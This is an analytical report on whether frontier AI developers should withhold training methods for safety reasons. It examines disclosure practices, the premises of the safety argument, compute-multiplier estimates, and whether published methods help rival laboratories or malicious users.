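# Withholding frontier AI training methods to reduce catastrophic risk

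## What frontier developers withhold and the safety argument for it

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2018 OpenAI still described itself as publishing most of its research. Today a leading developer publishes hundreds of pages on what a new model can do, but less than a page on how it made the model.

Developers withhold much of this for commercial reasons, since a rival who learns a method can copy it. But they also give a safety reason. They argue that publication may speed up the whole field, erase a careful company's lead of some months over its nearest competitor, and give strong methods to less careful companies or states. Whether this argument is right doesn't depend on whether the company making it is sincere. Anyone deciding whether to withhold a particular method needs to know if the argument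 holds, and that depends on what there is to withhold.

### How developers train a frontier model

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists training data, computation ("compute") and improved algorithms as the three main ingredients of better AI. Training uses these to produce weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model.

Developers start with the architecture, the mathematical structure that the weights fill in. Most language models are variants of the Transformer, a 2017 design in which the model computes how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. A developer could publish how many weights its model has, how they are arranged and where the model differs from the standard design.

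A developer could also describe where its training text comes from, how staff filter out duplicates and junk, and how much of each kind of text they use. Some of the text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it, and the developer could describe how it produces that text.

In pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A developer could publish the optimisation method used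 in pretraining (the rule for shifting the weights and its settings), the total compute, and the engineering that lets thousands of chips work on one model.

A run of this size costs too much to tune by trial and error, so developers tune small runs and extrapolate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the form of the curve OpenAI used, *L*(*C*) = *aC^b* + *c*, where *L* is the final loss, *C* is the training compute, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to OpenAI's smaller models, and *c* is the loss that more compute cannot remove. Using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the full run began.

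The last stage of training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used on GPT-4, the grades come from people's judgments of the answers. RLHF did little for raw ability at the time, as OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams with and without it. By contrast, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful and honest. Developers that don't disclose their RL methods are therefore probably withholding more now than they were in 2023. A developer could publish the tasks, the scoring procedures, the algorithm and the share of compute it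 spends on RL.

Developers run many experiments that fail. Papers seldom report these failures, but a rival that knew about them could avoid repeating them.

In this report, "training method" means any knowledge of how to build a model, from the architecture to the use of compute. A recipe is the full combination of choices and settings that produced one particular model. A developer can publish a method without disclosing the recipe.

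### Methods, weights, access and safety tests

Debates about "openness" often conflate several different acts. Publishing a method gives outsiders knowledge, but they still need chips, data and staff to use it. Releasing the weights gives them the finished model, which anyone with adequate hardware can run and modify, and the developer cannot take it back. However, outsiders cannot learn from the weights alone how to make a better model.

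Offering access to a model gives away less than releasing its weights, because users send requests and get answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two levels of access. Fable is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Rivals can still copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. A report of safety tests gives away less still, because outsiders can't use it to build or run a model.

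Evidence about one of these acts often has little bearing on another. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls OpenAI's earlier nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early and weak model, "a misplaced worry". It may have been misplaced for those weights, which could only ever be GPT-2, but a training method can carry over to much stronger models than the one its inventors first tried it on.

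*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) argues that openness varies along more than one dimension. It separates strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines, from technical information, which it divides further. Papers and data seemed less dangerous to share than code, because an outsider who has only the paper must still find settings that work. Any estimate of what a publication gives away needs to account for that difficulty.

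Machine-learning researchers also distinguish between what must be shared and what may be withheld, but they draw the line differently from the companies. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019. Of these, 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22 per cent thought the same of the trained model. A majority, 59 per cent, also supported review before publication for work with some chance of harm, which is similar to an idea in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Only 17 per cent of those contacted took part, and the survey predates GPT-3. Still, a developer that sells access to a model but does not describe its methods departs from the strongest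 sharing norm in that survey.

### From GPT-3 to the system cards of 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and disclosed the size of the model and its training data. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, could therefore report that GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and had learned from 570 gigabytes of text. The participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from making the model and its training data larger. This was arguably the most useful lesson a competitor could have taken from GPT-3, and it was clear from the published figures.

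Three years later OpenAI described GPT-4's training in two sentences, which said that the model was a Transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It plotted the loss curve with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could see that its forecast of the model's loss was accurate without learning how much compute the model used. OpenAI said it planned to give more detail to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

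Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company kept details of GPT-4 secret primarily because of competition, and that safety would become an important reason in the future, as models grew capable of serious harm. By his account, the safety argument for withholding those details rested mostly on what later models were expected to be able to do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, shows current practice. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. This one runs to more than 200 pages, on subjects from biological weapons to honesty under pressure, but covers training in less than one page. The training summary states that the data were a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, that Anthropic removed duplicates, and that "rigorous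 post-training" followed. It omits the model's size, architecture and amount of compute, and does not describe the reinforcement learning. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, lists much the same gaps for the previous version. When version 5.2 came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary.

Developers have become more open about how fast they are progressing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend of its pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, remarking that labs rarely share such data. A loss curve shows how good a developer's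 pretraining has become but reveals little about how it got there, so a developer can disclose its progress while keeping its methods secret. In Krakovna's terms, such a curve is closer to strategic information than to technical information.

### The safety reasons developers give

The oldest of these statements is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, where the company predicts that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards becomes more important. OpenAI also expresses concern there about race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to give up safety for speed because each fears losing to the others. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company has not withdrawn the prediction. The Charter's standing is less clear, however, because the five principles that Altman presented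 in April 2026 as guiding the company's work don't mention publishing research.

In 2023, Anthropic defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including work that makes language models more efficient or improves RL algorithms. It wrote that it generally does not publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It distinguished capabilities research from research on making models honest and harmless and on checking whether they are. The boundary is unclear for some work, such as RLHF, which Anthropic counts as safety research but acknowledges also has economic value. A developer that publishes safety work and withholds capabilities work must therefore decide for itself how to classify such cases.

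That statement also remained on Anthropic's site in mid-2026, and the company has since applied the same reasoning to what its models will help with, as well as to what it publishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, describes filters that block requests for help with building frontier models, including work on pretraining pipelines or chip design. Anthropic's stated concern is that other developers would build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it says it is uncertain how severe the risk is. This argument is more precise than the 2023 version because it attributes the risk to developers who may lack such safeguards.

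The most recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a developer is withholding information for safety or for commercial advantage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company protecting its sales would redact the same information as one worried about an AI race, so the safety argument has to be judged on its own merits.

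### The argument in five premises

"Catastrophic risk" here means loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them; misuse that causes mass casualties, for instance with a biological weapon; and conflict between states. The threat models in Anthropic's June card are similar, covering misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, help with chemical and biological weapons, and automated research fast enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

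With that settled, the case for withholding a training method runs as follows.

1. The method gives a real advantage: a developer that has it gets a more capable model, or the same model sooner or more cheaply.
2. Others would use it. At least one developer that lacks the method has the means and the will to apply it.
3. Silence delays them.
4. The delay reduces catastrophic risk.
5. The costs of silence, to safety research among other things, are smaller than that reduction.

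Therefore the developer should withhold the method.

Any of these can be false while the other four are true. A technique that works well in small training runs may not help at the frontier. A method for coordinating a hundred thousand chips is no use to a laboratory that owns two thousand. A rival may think of the same idea three weeks later, or hire someone who knows it, in which case withholding it delays the rival by only three weeks.

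The fourth premise turns an observation about competition into a claim about safety. Diffusion is the spread of a method to other developers by any route, and proliferation is diffusion to actors who are more likely to cause or permit a catastrophe. Slowing diffusion helps only if it slows proliferation, or if the leading developer uses the extra months for something other than building faster. Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness, as Krakovna reports it, attributes the long-run danger of sharing technical information to the race between developers. A delay can also reduce the risk of one of the three kinds of catastrophe while raising the risk of another. For example, keeping a method from a reckless company might alarm a rival state that fears being left behind.

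A drawback of withholding a method is that outside researchers may need it to find a flaw that many models share.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose the first premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This figure does not settle whether to withhold, because a developer can publish later what it withholds today but cannot recall what it has published. Still, strong evidence for one premise cannot make up for a guess at another. In its 2023 sentence, Anthropic assumes that publication would speed others up, which combines the first three premises, and does not mention the costs.

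## How much advantage a training method gives

The first premise of the safety argument is that a training method gives its owner a real advantage. A rival gains less from hearing that a method works than from having the settings and the data. The gain also depends on the rival's compute, because some methods help little in a small training run but a great deal in a large one.

### What each kind of information saves a rival

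A rival that learns only that a method works still has to do all the engineering, but it knows which experiments are worth running. This matters most when the method looks poor in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that reduces the memory it needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits weren't apparent until models grew. A laboratory that knew a much larger model used it would have had a reason to ignore the small tests.

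A rival who learns the idea behind a training method knows what to build, and the idea can be very short. A mixture of experts, for example, saves computation by using only some parts of the model for each token. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates the saving at about a factor of two, or perhaps three for the highly optimised version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built. On these rough figures, a rival with only the idea would get most of the benefit but would have to work out the optimisations to get the rest.

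Settings are the numbers that make an idea work, and they can take a lot of compute to find even when they are easy to use. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, but it favoured size too heavily. The correction, known as Chinchilla, came in 2022. It is little more than a ratio, which any rival could apply at once, but Byrnes points out that finding the error took a series of massive training runs. Bad settings can also make a good method look useless. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older optimisation method when they used large batches of text. Other researchers have made that method perform almost as well as the modern one by choosing the right settings.

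Data may be worth more than any of these. Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that the saving comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), engineering for particular chips (2.5) and better data (8). A rival could repeat a developer's text filtering from a description of it, but would still lack the data the developer had bought. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

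A rival that learns of a lab's negative results can skip experiments that would fail. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Finding out which ones fail takes a large training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula that can be used for a rough estimate of the benefit, in which progress in training methods is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Suppose a rival learns that a fifth of its planned experiments would fail. If it moves the staff and chips to other experiments, it has 25 per cent more of both for useful work, and its progress speeds up by 25 per cent. If it can move only the chips, its progress speeds up by about 11 per cent.

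Some of the skill involved in training is never published and spreads mostly when engineers change jobs. For example, when a developer adds more chips to a training run, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and engineers have to find ways to keep all the chips busy. The solutions depend on the particular chips and the size of the run, so a rival with different hardware has to redo much of the work.

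### Why some methods pay off only at large scale

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a method reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. With a multiplier of 3, a developer can match its old model using a third of the compute. Some methods have about the same multiplier at every scale, while others have a larger one in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts gives a multiplier of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 in a run of 10^25.

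The loss curves that developers fit to small runs show how a method's advantage can grow with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that compute can remove is *aC*^(−α) under an old method and *bC*^(−β) under a new one, where *C* is the training compute. If α and β are equal, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If β is larger, the loss falls faster under the new method, and the multiplier (the compute the old method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new method uses) grows in proportion to *C*^(β/α − 1). A small experiment might then show almost no benefit from a method that would reduce the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of ten.

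Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training small models of up to 29 million weights. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then reversed four refinements adopted since 2017 in a modern Transformer. This made the model less efficient but barely changed how its loss fell with scale. Most single refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

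Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to about 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient at that scale since the LSTM. The move to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At the smallest scales, they estimated a total gain of less than a factor of 100. A laboratory with little compute would therefore have received only a small part of the benefit from the same published papers.

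Josephson's team reached a similar result with a smaller version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5, while published estimates for the Transformer at large scale range from 10 to 50. Josephson argues that laboratories with a lot of compute also find scale-dependent methods more easily, because their "small" experiments can use hundreds of chips, enough to show the effect.

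The main criticism of Gundlach and colleagues, made in the Epoch AI essay, is that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations. They also leave out reinforcement learning and take their figures for data from other papers. The essay accepts that scale matters but gives data at least as much weight, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Its author guesses that all methods together improve efficiency about tenfold a year (range 2 to 50), whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1-fold. Their finding that some methods give a larger advantage at larger scale is better supported than their factor of 352.

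Even if they are right, a method's dependence on scale gives little protection against a close competitor. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The previous year's methods would have needed 10^26, so the new methods give a multiplier of about 3.3. With a third of the company's compute, they still give a multiplier of 2.5. A rival with that much compute would lose some of the benefit, though one with a thousandth of the leader's compute might lose nearly all of it. Withholding methods that depend on scale therefore mostly affects other large developers.

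### How much compute explains at the frontier

If compute decides who leads, a withheld method gives only a small advantage. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and calculated its training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. They then fitted this regression:

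ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*C*) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the score, the left-hand side is its log-odds, and *C* is the training compute. The term δ captures progress that all developers share in a given period, ν captures how efficient a particular developer is, and ε is the remainder specific to each model. Dividing an effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. For example, β is 0.79 and δ for the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress over roughly two years had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

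Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They base that range on two models. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model from the first period, and 88 per cent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best from the last. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, far more than any estimate of what better methods contributed. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

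Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute major developers needed to score 15 per cent on the test fell 50-fold, which also makes such models cheaper for malicious users. Private methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the fall. Microsoft got up to 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

The study gives little evidence, however, about the companies whose secrecy is at issue here. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each appear about ten times as efficient as small developers, but none of these effects is statistically significant. Taking β as exact, the standard error for OpenAI gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 550 times the efficiency of small developers, so its private methods could have given it no advantage or a very large one. The efficiency of models from the same developer also varied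 by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A company's own methods evidently don't guarantee an efficient model, so a rival that copied one of those methods might not get the full benefit either.

### What undisclosed compute does to the estimates

In December 2026 Kaplan gave a very different account of what drives progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the article, describes his claim that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably less. As research becomes more productive, he said, a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect,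 added that outsiders have tended to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

Such overestimates would bias a study like that of Mertens and colleagues. If outsiders overestimate a developer's undisclosed compute, the regression attributes gains from better methods to compute. The compute figures for 16 of the proprietary models are outside guesses, including the 10^27.6 operations for GPT-4.5. At that figure, the growth in compute since Llama 2 should have raised the log-odds of the top score by 2.9, but they rose by only 2.5, even with better methods. The regression therefore treats GPT-4.5 as unusually inefficient, but an inflated guess would produce the same pattern. If the true figure were ten times lower and β stayed the same, compute would still explain most of the rise, 2.1 of the 2.5.

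Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the guessed figures and found that compute still mattered most at the frontier. This supports the general pattern, but the rerun leaves out the large proprietary models whose methods are secret. The guesses can be far off. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he concluded from the company's disclosure that several of them probably used less than 10^26. An error of that size is as large as the benefit of a very good training method.

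Undisclosed compute can also make methods look better than they are. A developer may use a large model to write the training data for a small one. According to the Epoch AI essay, researchers usually count only the compute that went into the small model, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. This may explain part of Microsoft's factor of 61, since Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic data.

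A more serious limitation is that the study excludes models trained to reason at length before they answer, whose compute is harder to count. Much of the recent progress came from this kind of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same pretraining loss on OpenAI's curve, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than either but scores 137. The best model in the study was therefore weaker than one OpenAI had already released. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so methods don't account for all of this difference. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

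Some evidence comes from METR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's actual training compute figures while assessing the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Tadepalli replies that the compute Anthropic uses for experiments explains much of the acceleration. Kaplan also still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer with more compute can find more methods, so part of its apparent advantage in methods comes from having more chips.

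Mertens and colleagues are probably right that compute explained most of the differences between conventional models up to early 2025, and Kaplan, who can see the actual figures, is probably right that methods have mattered more since. But a developer deciding whether to withhold a method needs to know how much it would add to the compute its rivals already have. Compute can explain nearly all of a 5,000-fold difference between two models, and a method that gives a threefold improvement can still put one company ahead of another with the same number of chips.

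### From a compute multiplier to months

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. A method with a multiplier *m* gives its owner *m* times the effective compute of a rival that is otherwise equal. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches the owner's present level after *t* years, where *g^t* = *m*. In months, the rival is behind by

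12 · ln(*m*) / ln(*g*).

Epoch AI's list of estimates includes one by Ho and colleagues (2025) that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, *g* is 6 if the rival's training compute stays constant and 24 if it also grows fourfold a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Companies also use compute for experiments and for serving customers, so the compute in a single training run may grow more slowly.

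For *m* = 3, the rival is 7.4 months behind at *g* = 6 and 4.1 months behind at *g* = 24. Three is a realistic value for an important advance, since Nesov guesses that the new pretraining methods of 2026 together gave about that much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, all of which the table covers. The outer columns show how much the uncertainty about *g* affects the rival's lag. In one, methods improve twofold a year with constant compute. In the other, methods improve fiftyfold a year and compute grows fourfold.

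| Multiplier *m* | *g* = 2 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 24 | *g* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 1.2 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 3 | 19 months | 7.4 months | 4.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 15.4 months | 8.7 months | 5.2 months |

A typical small improvement is thus worth about a month or less at *g* = 6 or above, which is hardly a reason on its own to withhold it. There is more reason to withhold a collection of them. Ten improvements of 1.2 each would multiply to 6.2, which is worth nearly seven months at *g* = 24. This is an upper estimate, because improvements tend to overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9.

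The formula assumes that the rival has nothing equivalent and would get the same multiplier at its own scale. A rival that already uses a similar method is less far behind than the formula suggests, as is a small laboratory if the method helps only in large training runs. The formula also assumes that *g* is steady and doesn't depend on the method. If the method produces a model that speeds up research, the owner's effective compute will grow faster and the gap will widen. The gap lasts only until the rival finds or obtains the method and has trained a model with it.

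Reinforcement learning fits the formula least well. A method that gives a model a new ability may have no fixed multiplier, because more compute under the old method might never produce that ability. Epoch AI lists one estimate that the step to early reasoning models was worth about ten times the compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. That would put a rival without the method 8.7 months behind at *g* = 24 and 15.4 months behind at *g* = 6. The gap would be smaller on tasks where step-by-step reasoning helps less.

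## Whether publication helps malicious users or mainly rival laboratories

Critics of secrecy object that published training details hardly matter to misuse, because a terrorist can't afford to train a frontier model and would gain more from using an existing one. A method that cuts compute threefold saves months for a company with a hundred thousand chips, but it gives a criminal with ten chips the equivalent of only thirty, which is still far too few to train a frontier model. Anthropic's recent explanations for withholding information fit the critics' view, since they mention other developers and not terrorists.

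### What a frontier training run costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less, according to Kaplan, so 10^26 is a reasonable round figure for a frontier run.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. Newer chips would lower the cost, while experiments, data and salaries would raise it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 and a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4.

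The need for skilled staff is another barrier, though its cost is harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large compute budget doesn't guarantee a powerful model without talented researchers.

None of this stops a large company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling*. Some of the organisations that used the rest could afford a frontier training run.

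Using an existing model costs almost nothing by comparison. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example from Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

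Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. Even if Zhu is right, buying answers is still far cheaper than training a model to produce them.

An attacker who wants to avoid a hosted model's safeguards can download open weights and modify them. So for general-purpose models, the objection is mostly right today.

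This argument fails for some specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train. On the assumptions above, that is about 70 chip-hours, or $140. They warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. Training such a tool would still require suitable data and expertise, but the price of compute would not be an obstacle.

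### Who can use what a developer publishes

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They start with what attackers could learn without the publication, either by discovering the method themselves or from one another. They exclude the possibility that another research group will publish it, because every group could use that possibility to justify publishing. They want researchers to ask instead what policy the whole field should follow. This is sensible advice for setting a norm, but a single developer can't set its rivals' policies. If a rival will publish the same method next month, withholding it delays attackers by only a month.

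Attackers can use a published method only if they notice the publication, understand it, and have whatever it leaves out, such as chips, data or practical skill. They can sometimes misuse defensive research too, for example by using a published detector of fake text to train a model that evades it.

These conditions mean that publication most helps people who can apply a method but can't discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A deep insight is most useful to skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled groups, because skilled ones could write their own from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who can't pay for training.

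Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to apply it. Publication helps them if it leads more people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it before attackers act. Software flaws often meet these conditions because programmers can write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. By contrast, criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no patch can remove.

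Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from examples rather than data, mostly examples of fake text and speech. A training method is even less like a software flaw than fake text or speech is. It resembles their example of a centrifuge design, which would help a country enrich uranium for a bomb but not help anyone build a better bunker.

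Their main analysis covers only deliberate misuse. In an appendix they suggest replacing the attacker with someone who uses the technology negligently, and the same questions then apply to a careless laboratory. The important difference is that the danger comes from a defect in the technology itself, so a developer could delay publication until it had fixed the defect.

### A large-run method and a fine-tuning method

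Suppose a developer finds a way to keep tens of thousands of chips busier, which cuts the cost of its largest runs by a third. Publishing the method would help only organisations that have that many chips and haven't already solved the problem. These are rival developers and perhaps some states, which differ in how careful they are. Criminals couldn't use the method, and neither could most universities or small companies. It would also give little help to people who defend against cyberattacks or epidemics, since they can buy access to a better model without knowing how its developer trained it.

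Now suppose a researcher finds a way to pick a few thousand texts that make a finished model much better at one narrow scientific task. Training a finished model further on a small dataset is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations by the usual formula (6 × weights × tokens), which is three chip-hours, or about $6. The model is too large to fit on one chip, but anyone can rent several for an afternoon.

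Such cheap techniques can have large effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that individual improvements made after pretraining usually help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. If the task is dangerous and suitable open weights exist, publishing the fine-tuning method immediately helps malicious users. Publication also helps some defenders, because a company about to release a model's weights could first check what the method does to them, but it can't protect weights that people have already downloaded.

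The fine-tuning method is also easier to rediscover than the large-run method, which an outsider can't easily work out without a cluster to test it on. Anyone can afford a $6 experiment, so withholding the result may not delay a skilled attacker for long, although it could still stop people who can follow instructions but not do research. The methods that small groups could use soonest are therefore often the ones that other people are most likely to rediscover.

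### How efficiency gains reach small groups

The best reply to the objection about cost is that today's frontier training runs will not stay expensive. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A method that only large companies can use this year may later help bring the same capability within a criminal's budget.

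Pilz and colleagues set this out in a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars. The price of hardware determines how much compute that buys, *b* = *f*_h(*i*), and the efficiency of its methods determines how well the resulting model performs, *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Together,

*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)).

When hardware gets cheaper or methods improve, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed sum also buys a higher level of performance, which they call the performance effect.

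They illustrate these effects with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. After one round of improvements the large developer can, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large developer has moved well beyond X. In reality its lead may grow even faster, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

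A large developer's lead helps it protect others only in some cases. It might use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology even a much better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped design. The danger then depends on whether the attacker has reached the capability needed to design the agent, however far ahead the leader is. A lead is also less useful where performance has a ceiling, because the leader stops improving while others catch up.

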